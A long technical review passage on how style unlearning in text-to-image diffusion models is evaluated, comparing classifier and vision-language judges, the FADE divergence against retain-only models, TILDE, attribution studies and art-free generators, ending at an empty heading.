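Shi and colleagues use GPT-5 to identify the style of generated images after removing the style of either Van Gogh or Kelly McKernan, a contemporary illustrator, from the image generator. They report accuracy for the classifiers in their other tests (97.3% for dog breeds and 99% for flowers), but justify using GPT-5 by citing recent work that judges generated images with large multimodal models. This is weaker evidence of reliability, particularly for McKernan, whose style GPT-5 may recognise less accurately than Van Gogh's.

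The best evidence on how much such judges disagree concerns a logo rather than a style. Shakibania and colleagues used four models to check the same sets of images for the Coca-Cola logo. In images that Liquid made with negative prompting, Phi-3.5-Vision reported the logo in 78% and LLaVA-1.5 in 77%, but Qwen2.5-VL in only 48% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31%. Whether negative prompting seems to have removed most of the logos therefore depends on which model checks the images.

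Obliviate removed the logo best on every generator according to all four models, so the top of the ranking was more reliable than the percentages. Qwen usually detected the fewest logos of the three open models, which Shakibania and colleagues attribute to weaker understanding of images and text. No one has shown that Qwen also misses traces of style, but if it does, the UA figures from George and colleagues are too high. A logo is much easier to define than a style, so I expect at least as much disagreement about styles.

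 Human ratings would help to settle such disagreements.

### What people see

In the paper that introduced ESD, Gandikota and colleagues report a user study of erased styles. Participants saw five real works by an artist and one further image, then rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that the further image was by the same artist or in the same style. The further image was another real work by that artist, a work by a similar artist, or an image generated by a model with or without the style removed. Thirteen participants each gave about 170 ratings, covering five modern artists and art series. Images from ESD-x received the lowest average ratings.

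Unlike most automatic tests, the study included works by similar artists. The ratings of these works show how high an image can score from a general resemblance, which provides a baseline for images generated after erasure. The result is good evidence that ESD-x made the imitations less convincing when the prompt named the artist.

The average rating from thirteen people is weaker evidence that every trace of the style had gone. An image can look unlike an artist's work because its subject is wrong or its quality is poor, and a few close imitations may barely change the average. The group is also small, and recognising an illustrator's habits may take more expertise than recognising Van Gogh's. A stronger study would ask people who know the artist's work to label individual images without knowing which model made them, then compare those labels with the classifier's.

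### Which way the errors run

When a classifier chooses among many styles, most of its errors make forgetting look more successful than it is. A classifier that guessed at random among 60 styles would pick the target about once in 60 images, for an unlearning accuracy (UA) of 98.3%, about the same as ESD-x's score in 2024. The benchmark's classifier was certainly not guessing on intact styles, but when an altered image confuses it, it will most likely choose a label that counts as successful forgetting.

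False alarms have the opposite effect and make unlearning look less successful than it was, as probably happened when ESD removed the sea. A style classifier might label any picture with thick brushstrokes "Van Gogh". With 60 possible labels, such errors can't be common for every style at once, but they could matter for a few.

When a vision-language model answers yes or no to whether an image shows the style, random answers would give an unlearning accuracy (UA) of 50%. A model that answers yes too readily would make good unlearning look poor, and one that answers yes only in obvious cases would make poor unlearning look good. CLIP scores can also err in both directions, since a cypress or a starry sky may keep the score high after the style has gone, while a ruined picture may lower it.

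The benchmark could also overstate forgetting because it defines "Van Gogh" as the look of a filter with that name. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could already imitate Van Gogh's paintings before Zhang and colleagues trained it on the filter. If unlearning removed the filter's look and the model went back to imitating the paintings, the benchmark's classifier might well count those images as successful unlearning.

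## Comparison with models trained without the style

A tester who has a retain-only model does not need a style judge to decide what counts as Van Gogh. The tester only checks whether the unlearned model and the retain-only model make the same pictures from the same prompts. In October 2025, Cho and colleagues introduced a measure for this comparison, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), and applied it to three styles from UnlearnCanvas.

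### How FADE compares two models

For any prompt, a generator makes some pictures often and others almost never, so each prompt has its own probability distribution over pictures. Let $p_r(x\mid c)$ be the probability density that the retain-only model gives to picture $x$ under prompt $c$, and $p_u(x\mid c)$ the density under the unlearned model. Then

$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x\mid c)}{p_u(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x\mid c)}{p_r(x\mid c)}\right]$$

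The symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unlearned model and the retain-only model is the sum of two KL divergences, each a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The first measures how much less likely the unlearned model is than the retain-only model to generate the retain-only model's images. The second swaps the two models. The sum is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

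Both halves of FADE are necessary because they detect different faults. Suppose the retain-only model produces blue watercolours for the prompt "Van Gogh". The first half is large if the unlearned model never produces blue watercolours, and the second half is large if it still produces images in Van Gogh's real style, which the retain-only model almost never does.

### Estimating it from denoising errors

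A language model gives a probability to each token, so the probability of a whole answer is easy to compute. A diffusion model builds a picture over many steps, and many paths can lead to the same picture, which makes the exact likelihood too expensive. Cho and colleagues therefore use the variational bound, a quantity that is never smaller than the negative log-likelihood and that splits into one denoising error for each step. Leaving out the prompt, their approximation for the first half is

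$$\mathbb E\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right]\approx\mathbb E\!\left[\sum_{t>1}\gamma_t\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_u(x_t,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_r(x_t,t)\|^2\Big)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the picture, $\epsilon_u$ and $\epsilon_r$ are the two networks' predictions of it, and $\gamma_t$ is a weight that depends only on the noise schedule. To calculate this half, a tester generates pictures with the retain-only model, adds noise to them at 100 evenly spaced steps, and compares how well the two networks predict the noise. If the unlearned network does much worse, those pictures are probably much less likely under the unlearned model. The tester then repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's pictures.

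The approximation assumes that the gap between the bound and the true likelihood is about the same for both models. The appendix also assumes that the two models differ little in the last denoising step, which the sum leaves out. Cho and colleagues justify both assumptions by noting that the models have the same architecture and learned from mostly the same data. This justification is reasonable for two retain-only models, but less so for an unlearned one. ESD, for example, does not fit the network to any set of pictures, so the network's denoising errors may not reliably indicate which pictures it makes.

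Guidance causes a similar problem, because guided pictures do not follow the distribution whose likelihood these errors estimate.

The estimate of a KL divergence can be negative, although the true value can't. Cho and colleagues take the absolute value of each half before adding them, so that a negative half cannot cancel a positive one. This makes sense if the negative values are sampling noise. But a clearly negative estimate would be a sign that the approximation had failed, and taking the absolute value would make it look like an ordinary distance.

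The noise schedule makes FADE's weight $\gamma_t$ largest at the least noisy steps, where the network fills in fine detail. A change in grain or sharpness could therefore affect the score substantially even if the colours and brushwork stayed the same.

The size of a FADE score is hard to interpret on its own. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512-pixel picture into 16,384 numbers. If each of these numbers followed an independent bell curve in two models, and the second model's curves were all shifted by 0.113 standard deviations, the symmetric KL divergence would be about 209. A shift of 0.011 would give about 2. Small differences add up across a picture, and a tenfold difference in the shift can produce a hundredfold difference in the score.

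Cho and colleagues measure a baseline by training retain-only models with three different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training pictures, and calculating FADE between them. An unlearned model that scored close to this baseline would differ from a retain-only model about as much as two retain-only models differ from each other.

### Three painters and four methods

The original model in the style experiment was a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on 50 of the benchmark's styles. Cho and colleagues removed Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh from it, one at a time, with each of four methods: ESD, SalUn, EraseDiff (the constrained method of Wu and colleagues) and Scissorhands. Scissorhands resets the weights most sensitive to the forgotten data and then retrains the network. In the table, UA comes from the benchmark's classifier, and a lower FADE means a closer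 match to retraining. The retain-only row compares retain-only models with each other.

| Model | Monet UA | Monet FADE | Picasso UA | Picasso FADE | Van Gogh UA | Van Gogh FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.4 | 0% | 86.0 | 0% | 108.2 |
| Retain-only | 100% | 0.27 | 99% | 1.03 | 99% | 1.92 |
| ESD | 100% | 180.9 | 100% | 176.3 | 100% | 209.4 |
| EraseDiff | 99% | 334.7 | 100% | 341.5 | 98% | 327.8 |
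| SalUn | 74% | 214.6 | 89% | 213.3 | 26% | 216.9 |
| Scissorhands | 77% | 171.6 | 97% | 186.2 | 88% | 149.2 |

In all twelve cases, unlearning left the model further from the retain-only model than it was before. For Van Gogh, ESD nearly doubled the distance and EraseDiff tripled it, although the classifier detected almost no trace of the style in either model's pictures. ESD and retraining have nearly the same UA, but measured by FADE, ESD is about a hundred times further from a retain-only model than another retain-only model is.

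Some of the distance comes from general damage to the model. The classifier recognised 98% of the original model's pictures in other styles. For the models that had unlearned Van Gogh, it recognised 72% with ESD, 66% with EraseDiff and 51% with Scissorhands. These figures come from other prompts and aren't part of the FADE scores in the table, but a method that damages other styles has probably also changed more than the style itself on prompts for the target style.

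SalUn's UA for Van Gogh was only 26%, so the classifier still labelled about three quarters of the pictures as Van Gogh, much as it did with the original model. Accuracy on the other styles was 94%. If most of the pictures had barely changed, FADE should have stayed close to the original model's 108, but it was twice that. Something other than the presence of the style therefore added about 100 to the score. SalUn may have changed fine details that have little effect on the classifier but are weighted heavily in FADE, or the assumption about equal gaps may fail.

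The retain-only models aren't an exact match for the task either. Cho and colleagues trained them without any of the three painters' styles, while each unlearned model lost only one. A model trained on every style except Van Gogh's might respond to his name with something close to the benchmark's Monet style, which the retain-only models never learned. This mismatch probably also explains why the retain-only models had 93% accuracy on the 49 other styles, compared with the original model's 98%, since their training omitted two of those styles.

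### How a model draws a style it never learned

The pictures show that much of the distance comes from what the models draw in place of the missing style. When Cho and colleagues asked the retain-only models for Monet, they got broad mixtures of red and blue watercolour. "Picasso" produced dark browns and blues with wave patterns in the background, and "Van Gogh" produced a much cooler blue. These substitute styles were wrong, but they hardly varied between training seeds or between the benchmark's 20 kinds of object. Models unlearned with ESD and EraseDiff, the methods with the highest UA, instead drew fairly plain pictures with no particular style.

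These methods produce plain pictures because of how they are trained. ESD trains the named prompt towards, and then past, the result of an empty prompt. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar approach, now usually called Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat "Van Gogh painting" as just "paintings". Novello, Fontana and colleagues point out in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* that most methods reduce the squared difference between the network's outputs for the target and for a substitute concept, which implicitly reduces a KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions. Many of these methods therefore already bring two distributions together, but one of them belongs to a substitute that an engineer chose. Unless that substitute happens to match what a retain-only model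 would draw, better training won't bring FADE to zero.

Cho and colleagues argue that the plain pictures also reveal the removal. If a model produces vivid pictures for 49 styles and plain ones only for Van Gogh, an observer can guess that someone removed his style. They call this a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. A retain-only model does not reveal a removal this way, because it applies some style even when it doesn't know the style name.

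The argument is plausible, but Cho and colleagues support it only with sample pictures and don't measure how often an observer would guess correctly. An observer would also need to know how the model responds to names it never learned, which they could test by asking for a few invented styles. The harm also depends on the case. If a private person asks a company to delete pictures of them, the fact of the deletion may be sensitive, whereas an artist who demands that a company remove their style may well want everyone to know.

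### A large distance without the style

Cho and colleagues conclude that methods with excellent unlearning accuracy "obfuscate rather than truly forget". FADE alone can't support that conclusion, because a large FADE shows that an unlearned model differs from one trained only on the retained data, and the difference may have nothing to do with the target style.

Suppose that every picture from a prompt naming Van Gogh shows the target style, the retain-only model's substitute style, or no style, and that a perfect judge can tell which. The table gives invented shares of each kind for five models, along with the symmetric KL divergence from the retain-only model.

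| Model | Target style | Substitute style | Plain | UA | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 99% | 0 |
| Original | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2% | 8.63 |
| A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 99% | 3.73 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 80% | 0.61 |
| C | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 | over 99.99% | 14.62 |

To calculate the distance between two models, the difference between their shares of each kind of picture is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of those shares, and the results are added up. Model A produces the target style as often as the retain-only model does, so its entire distance comes from plain pictures replacing the substitute style, which adds $2\times0.81\times\ln 10=3.73$. Model B produces the target style twenty times as often as the retain-only model, but this adds only $0.19\times\ln 20=0.57$, and the other two kinds of picture add 0.04. B is therefore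 about six times closer to the retain-only model than A is, although one in five of B's pictures still shows the style it was supposed to forget.

Model C shows that unlearning can leave a model further from the retrained model than it was before. C has practically stopped producing the target style, but its distance from the retrained model is 14.62, compared with 8.63 for the original. C also almost never draws the substitute style, and KL divergence becomes large when one model nearly rules out pictures that the other makes all the time. FADE can therefore increase after unlearning even if the model has completely forgotten the target style.

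The real results contain a case like A and B. For Van Gogh, Scissorhands has the lowest, and therefore best, FADE of the four methods, at 149.2 against ESD's 209.4. But the classifier still found the style in 12% of Scissorhands' pictures and in none of ESD's. Scissorhands also damaged image quality more, with an FID of 102.4 against ESD's 67.8.

A small FADE does not show that a model has lost the style, because Cho and colleagues calculate it on prompts such as "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style". The one-line prompt replacement described earlier swaps "Van Gogh" for "art". If an engineer instead swapped in a good description of what a retain-only model draws for that name, FADE could fall close to the baseline while other words could still produce the original style in full. A tester could calculate FADE on other prompts too, but the published style scores, like UA, cover only prompts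 that name the target.

FADE is still useful for what it does measure. It distinguishes plain pictures from a substitute style or static, which UA cannot do.

### What the retain-only models had already seen

A comparison with a retain-only model also depends on what that model never saw. Cho and colleagues define it as a model trained from scratch on the retained data, but for the style experiment they don't state which weights training started from. On *FADE UnlearnCanvas*, the download page for the original model, the user sungjuncho describes that model as the benchmark authors' own version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

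The retain-only models almost certainly started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as well. Without the three painters, the benchmark has 18,800 pictures in the remaining 47 styles, far too few to train a text-to-image model from scratch. The retain-only models' FID was 49.8, nearly the same as the original model's 49.0, which would be very surprising if they had been trained only on those pictures. George and colleagues, who later built retain-only models for the same measure, state that they started from a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

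Pretrained image generators already know the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso. Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh and Monet from pretrained generators, which made sense only because those generators could already imitate them. In the supplement to the ESD paper, Gandikota (2023) measured how much pictures changed after ESD erased each of five famous artists, including Van Gogh and Picasso, and found large changes for the erased styles.

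The retain-only models had probably not been trained on images made with the benchmark's "Van Gogh" filter, but they had very probably been trained on his paintings, which changes what several of the results mean.

The substitute styles may partly reflect the painters' real styles. Cho and colleagues attribute the substitutes' consistency to the prompt, which they think gives enough guidance even when the model doesn't know the style. But all these models probably started from the same weights, and so with the same associations with the words "Van Gogh". A cool blue with waves in the background fits *The Starry Night* fairly well, though that may be a coincidence, since waves also appeared for Picasso. One could check by comparing the substitute styles with what Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws for the same prompts before any further training.

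The common starting point would also make the baseline low, because models that start from the same weights and train on the same pictures in a different order tend to end up close together. Two generators trained from scratch, with different random starting weights, might differ by much more than 1.92. The distance between ESD and retraining would remain, but the hundredfold ratio may reflect the similarity of the retain-only models as much as ESD's poor performance.

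Comparison with a retain-only model can penalize more thorough removal. In this experiment, "equivalent to retraining" means equivalent to a model that never saw one photo filter, and such a model may still imitate Van Gogh's paintings passably. Suppose that one method removes only the filter and another also removes the ability to imitate the paintings. An artist who complains about imitations would prefer the second method, but it may well score worse because the retain-only model never lost the paintings.

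### Training towards a distribution

If most methods miss the retain-only model because they aim at something else, an obvious remedy is to choose a better aim. TILDE, the method that George and colleagues published in July 2026, starts by writing down the distribution that the unlearned model should have. They look for the distribution closest to the original model's, measured by KL divergence and averaged over prompts, in which pictures show little of the unwanted concept on average. The solution is

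$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(x\mid c)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(c)}$$

where $E(x)$ is a penalty for showing the concept, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $Z(c)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Pictures with no penalty keep their relative odds. If the original model drew portraits twice as often as landscapes among its harmless pictures, the unlearned model should too.

The penalty depends on $s(x)$, a picture's average CLIP similarity to a few short descriptions of the concept. In the practical version, which absorbs $\beta$ into the scale $\lambda$,

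$$E(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau\\ \lambda\left(e^{\alpha(s(x)-\tau)}-1\right) & \text{if } s(x)>\tau\end{cases}$$

George and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and choose $\lambda$ from values between 0.5 and 5. With the style threshold of 0.20, a picture with a similarity of 0.30 keeps 18% of its original weight when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 0.02% when $\lambda$ is 5.

Training the model to follow this distribution is hard because $Z(c)$ can't be computed. George and colleagues use a generative flow network, a technique for training a model to produce outputs in proportion to given weights. At each denoising step, the new model should give more probability to next states that tend to lead to harmless pictures. If the weight $F_t$ measures this tendency for a half-finished picture, the new model's step probability divided by the original's should equal $F_{t-1}/F_t$. Multiplying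 these ratios over all steps cancels every weight except the first and last. The last weight is $e^{-E(x)}$, so the finished pictures have the right proportions.

During training, the model generates an image, CLIP scores it, and the gradient of the penalty is used to correct the noise predictions. Training changes only small matrices added to the attention layers and takes three to five hours per concept on one A100 GPU. George and colleagues prove that the model reaches the target distribution if the ratios hold exactly, but they note that the training loss doesn't guarantee this because it matches only the gradients of the ratios.

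Sampling in proportion helps the model retain unrelated content. In a test on the cartoon character Pikachu, George and colleagues replaced this training with one that simply rewarded pictures without the character. Unlearning accuracy stayed at 98%, but accuracy on unrelated prompts fell to 33%, compared with 88% for TILDE. The rewarded model had concentrated on a few safe pictures. Removing the threshold, so that every picture received some penalty, reduced accuracy on related characters to 8%.

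For styles, the table compares TILDE with five of the ten other methods and variants in the study. The two columns cover slightly different styles. Accuracy, as judged by Qwen2.5-VL, is averaged over cartoon style, Van Gogh and Monet. FADE is averaged over Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet, each measured against its own retain-only model.

| Method | UA | Accuracy on related concepts | Accuracy on unrelated prompts | FADE |
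|---|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 88% | 76% | 84% | 130 |
| UCE | 29% | 93% | 87% | 138 |
| Concept Ablation | 86% | 72% | 87% | 152 |
| ESD-x | 70% | 71% | 82% | 200 |
| EraseDiff | 32% | 85% | 88% | 287 |
| MACE | 100% | 3% | 1% | 67,370 |

MACE, a method designed to remove many concepts at once, has a perfect UA because its models can barely draw anything, and this failure is clear from its FADE score. Qwen classified about 70% of UCE's pictures as still having the style, yet UCE has the second-best FADE score in the study. UCE resembles model B in the invented example. Concept Ablation is more like model A, because it removed far more of the style but had a slightly worse FADE score.

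TILDE has the best FADE and one of the higher style UAs (95% for Van Gogh, 87% for Monet and 82% for cartoon style). But it leads UCE on FADE by only 8 points, and George and colleagues don't report variation between training runs, so the order of the top two could easily change. TILDE's advantage over UCE in removing the style is much clearer.

They also don't report FADE for the original model, which would show whether TILDE brought it closer to the retrained model. Cho and colleagues' earlier experiment offers a rough guide. Averaged over the same three painters, its scores were 189 for ESD and 335 for EraseDiff, fairly close to the 200 and 287 here. The original model averaged 93. If the two sets of scores are comparable, TILDE's 130 means that it moved the model further from the retrained one, even though it targets a distribution.

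One reason may be that TILDE targets a reweighted version of the original model's distribution of pictures, while a retain-only model may respond to the same prompt with pictures the original would hardly ever make. In the invented example, the original draws the substitute style and plain pictures equally often, at 1% each. Reducing the target style to 1% and preserving the odds of the rest gives shares of 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495. The distance from the retain-only model is then 0.93, compared with 3.73 for model A. The two larger shares come entirely from scaling up the original's rare failures. If a model almost always produces Van Gogh's style when asked, TILDE has very few other responses to that prompt from which to build a good replacement.

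## Styles that appear without their artist in the training data

An unlearned model that produces something like Van Gogh's style may have kept some of what it learned from his paintings. It may also have put the style together from other pictures, or picked it up from examples that a tester supplied. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to know how well a model can produce a style that was absent from its training data. The retain-only models used with FADE can't show this because they probably started from weights trained on the painters' real work, but other experiments come closer.

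### Removing one artist at a time

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) asked how much a generated picture would change if one artist's work had been missing from the training data. Retraining a model for every artist would take too much computation, so they built each generator as an ensemble of separately trained diffusion models and averaged the models' predictions at every denoising step. To remove an artist, they switch off every model that was trained on that artist's work. The removal is exact because the remaining models were trained without it. They introduced the technique in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024).

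The method divides the training data by giving each artist a code, a string of 0s and 1s with one digit per component. A component trains on an artist's work only if its digit in that artist's code is 1. All codes are different but contain the same number of 1s. Any other artist's code therefore has a 1 in some position where the removed artist's code has a 0, so at least one surviving component has trained on that other artist's work. Twelve components allow 924 codes with six 1s each, which would be enough for the 744 artists in one of the models.

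They then generate the picture again from the same random noise, leaving out each artist in turn. If $y$ is the original picture, $y_{-i}$ the picture without artist $i$, and $d$ a measure of distance between pictures, the counterfactual radius is

$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,y_{-i})$$

A small radius means that removing any one artist from the training data doesn't change the generated image much. Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. They removed single images in 16 ensembles, all photographs of one person in six, and all works by one artist in two. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, whether they compared pixels or image features from a version of CLIP. They call this attribution decay.

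One of the two art ensembles, trained on 1,336 artworks, generated a picture whose closest match in the training data was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century work that may be by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When Campin's work was removed from the training data, the same noise produced a clearly different picture. The other ensemble was trained on 50,000 artworks, and one of its pictures most resembled a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work hardly changed the generated picture.

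Two ensembles provide little evidence about art. Judging by their sizes, the smaller training set was probably MetFaces, which contains faces cropped from artworks, and the larger one ArtBench, which contains whole works. If so, they differ in subject as well as size. There is better evidence for the general pattern, which Dai and Gifford found again with 1,282 models trained from scratch on handwritten digits, and also when they removed the same proportion of the data at every training set size. Switching off components also removes some of the influence of other artists, which should, if anything, exaggerate the change.

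For unlearning, the largest gap is that nobody prompted these models for Thomas Jones's style. Dai and Gifford tested text prompts only on photographs of faces. Their art result shows that a picture can resemble an artist's work without depending on it, but a model trained without Jones's paintings might still not connect the phrase "in the style of Thomas Jones" with his style. The radius also measures changes to the whole picture, so it doesn't isolate style.

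A small radius also does not mean that the artists had no influence, because causes can overlap. If the works of either of two similar painters would be enough to produce a picture, removing one painter changes nothing, though removing both might change a great deal. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that a piece of data did not affect an output if removing it leaves the output unchanged, but this reasoning fails in such cases. Dai and Gifford suspect that this redundancy causes attribution decay, and they limit their conclusion to removing one unit at a time.

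Redundancy could also keep a famous style available after the artist's work is gone from the training data. Asked about a generator trained without any of David Hockney's paintings, Dai called the case speculative but said that parodies and glimpses of *A Bigger Splash* in other images could still lead to something similar (Yavuz, 2026, *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*). CommonCanvas is a real example, as it learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's own photographs.

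### How many pictures a name needs

Asking for an artist by name is a harder test for a model that was not trained on the artist's work. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate an artist on request. Training models with different numbers of pictures would have been too expensive, so they compared artists who were already common or rare in the training data. They used two sets of 400 art styles, one classical and one modern, and generated 1,000 images per style from prompts such as "A painting in the style of [name]". They compared these images with the artist's training images using Contrastive Style Descriptors, the similarity measure designed for style, then used a statistical procedure to find the number of training images at which the scores jumped.

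For Stable Diffusion 1.5, similarity jumped at 112 training images for classical styles and 198 for modern ones. For version 2.1, the thresholds were 185 and 241. For classical styles, similarity was about 0.2 for artists with few or no training images and reached 0.76 for some of the most common artists. An art expert's ratings of images for 20 artists agreed with the estimated threshold in 95% of cases. The published version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025), reports thresholds of 200 to 700 images across art styles and human faces.

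Some artists seemed to need far fewer images, but searching captions for full names can miss most of an artist's work. Gustav Adolf Mossa had only 19 images under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa" alone. Anyone building a retain-only model with the same kind of search could leave most of an artist's work in the data.

The thresholds are rough because they come from comparing different artists. Artists who appear often in the training data may also have clearer captions or more consistent styles, either of which would make them easier to imitate. But the difference between rare and common artists is large, and Van Gogh, with about 213,000 images, is far above any of the thresholds. If an unlearned model still produces his style when a prompt names him, it almost certainly retained some knowledge of it, because a model trained without images linked to his name would be very unlikely to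 do so. This inference doesn't extend to prompts that only describe thick, swirling brushstrokes, because Verma and colleagues tested only prompts with names.

### A generator that has seen almost no paintings

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built a working generator from almost nothing but photographs, though Dai later told Yavuz that if you took every artwork out of the training data, "then obviously the model wouldn't exist." The training set began as a large collection of photographs captioned by a vision-language model. A first filter removed the 4.7% of images whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism". A second used CLIP to find images that matched art-related terms and removed another 16.7%, leaving about 9.1 million images.

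One of the researchers then looked through 10,000 of the remaining images and found art in 71, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but no paintings. Given the sample size, the full set could still contain up to about 2,700 paintings, so "art-free" is a slight exaggeration. The number by any one artist would very probably be well below the thresholds for imitation by name.

Ren and colleagues trained both the image generator and the image-compression network from scratch. They also replaced CLIP's text encoder with BERT, which had learned only from text. The resulting model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, may therefore have learned that Van Gogh was a painter, but not what his paintings look like.

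To teach the model a style, they added small trainable matrices, together called an adapter, to its denoising network and trained them for 1,000 steps on paintings by a single artist. They did this for 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings for each, about 22 on average. One part of the training loss ties the style to a made-up word in the prompt, and the other keeps the model's predictions unchanged when that word is absent.

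This was enough to imitate the style convincingly. The adapted model's images scored 0.34 for similarity to the artist's work, as measured by Contrastive Style Descriptors, while images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name scored 0.22. The adapted model's images followed the rest of the prompt slightly less well. In a user study, people saw three works by an artist and chose which of two generated images matched the style better. They preferred the adapted model to Stable Diffusion with the artist's name 76.2% of the time, based on the 42 participants and 2,242 responses left after attention checks.

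That comparison favours the adapted model, which had just trained on a hand-picked set of the artist's paintings. A fairer comparison would use the same adapter on both generators. Ren and colleagues did this for restyling existing pictures, and participants rated the two about equally. By their estimate, Stable Diffusion's training data may have included more than 191 million images containing art, but this gave it little visible advantage once both models had trained on the same few paintings.

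The researchers also trained an adapter on 11 works by the artist Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. Kenny thought the compositions were weak but recognised his gradation of landscapes and shapes, and said people who knew his work would recognise it too. He found the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time." This is one artist's reaction to selected pictures, though Kenny knows the style better than any paid rater.

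Methods that don't train the model gave a different result. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture during generation, scored 0.47 for style similarity on Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 on the art-free model. Ren and colleagues also tried textual inversion, which searches for a vector that can stand in for a word in the prompt and reproduce the example pictures. With the same Van Gogh paintings they had used for the adapter, the search succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed on the art-free model.

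So further training on the paintings could give the art-free model a style, but a prompt search using the same paintings could not. If a search recovers Van Gogh's style from an unlearned model, the paintings supplied to the search are unlikely to explain the whole result. But this control experiment covers only one painter and uses a model trained on almost no art. A model trained without Van Gogh but with Gauguin, Signac and thousands of later imitators might well have enough related material for the search to succeed.

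### Leaving out one style in UnlearnCanvas

In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) compared unlearned models directly with models trained without one style. They wanted to find out which styles in the training data contributed most to a given picture, using unlearning as a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all 60 styles in UnlearnCanvas, then trained 16 more models from the same starting weights, each without one style. They also made 16 unlearned models, each with one of the same styles removed.

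For a picture $x$ made from prompt $c$, the influence of style $k$ is

$$I_k(x,c)=\mathrm{ELBO}(x\mid c;\theta_{\text{full}})-\mathrm{ELBO}(x\mid c;\theta_{-k})$$

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the same kind of bound that FADE uses. $\theta_{-k}$ is either the retrained or the unlearned model without style $k$. A large difference means that the picture becomes much less likely without that style. Murata and colleagues ranked the 16 styles by their influence on each of 320 pictures, once with the retrained models and once with the unlearned ones. The prompts described the styles with terms such as "impasto" and "soft shading" but never named them.

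The two rankings had the same top style for 45.6% of the pictures. Chance would give about 6%, and ranking styles by their CLIP similarity to the picture gave 33.8%. On average, the rankings shared 40.5% of their top three styles. The correlation between the full rankings was only 0.239, where 1 would mean identical order. Unlearning therefore reproduced some of the effect of leaving a style out, but it often changed the model in other ways.

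Murata and colleagues trained the model to respond to a forgotten style as if the prompt had described a similar retained style. When they instead trained it to respond as if the prompt contained no style description, agreement on the top style fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The drop fits the comparison by Cho and colleagues, in which retain-only models produced a substitute style and unlearned models produced plain pictures.

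They ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where training every model from scratch was practical. The top class matched for 72.7% of pictures with their preferred method and 61.9% with a version of ESD. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the measure they used, the ELBO. When they replaced it with a more direct estimate of likelihood and kept the same retrained models, the two measures agreed on the top class for only 68.3% of pictures. A second set of retrained models with different random seeds would show how much more of the disagreement is due to chance.

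The style experiment has the same weakness as FADE's experiment, since its "retrained" models also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The benchmark's styles also overlap. Murata and colleagues allowed a term such as "watercolor" to apply to up to 20 styles, so a model that never trained on one of them could still learn much of its look from the others.

### How much a reappearing style proves

The strength of the evidence depends on a comparison. If a test brings out the target style, its value as evidence of kept knowledge is the ratio

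$$\frac{P(\text{style appears}\mid\text{model kept the knowledge})}{P(\text{style appears}\mid\text{model never learned it})}$$

Suppose a prompt describing Van Gogh's brushwork produces his style in 40 of 100 images from an unlearned model. If a retain-only model, trained without the data to be forgotten, produces it in 35, the result shows very little about whether unlearning was incomplete. If the retain-only model produces it in only one, some of the original training has almost certainly survived. The unlearned model's score is the same in both cases, so testers can't interpret it without the retain-only model's score.

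Tests that use further training need the same control. An unlearned model that imitates Van Gogh after 1,000 steps on 20 of his paintings has done no more than the art-free model could do, and the paintings may have supplied all the necessary information. A difference in learning speed would be more informative. If the unlearned model needed 50 steps and a retain-only model needed 1,000, that would suggest the unlearned model had kept something useful. Ren and colleagues compared finished adapters and didn't measure how quickly each model learned, so their result doesn't rule out such a gap.

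For an artist who wants the imitations to stop, it may not matter where the ability came from. Even retraining would not fully protect the artist, because anyone with the model's weights and a couple of dozen paintings could train an adapter to copy the style. Ren and colleagues acknowledge, about their own work, that if a few examples are enough to copy a style, keeping an artist's work out of the training data may not protect it.

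## Prompts that ask for the style without naming it

A model that has unlearned only Van Gogh's name should still produce images in his style when a prompt describes his paintings. Testing this requires only writing prompts, but few papers that propose unlearning methods do it. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) surveyed nine such papers and found only three that tried prompts without the target's name.

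### Forty artists in other words

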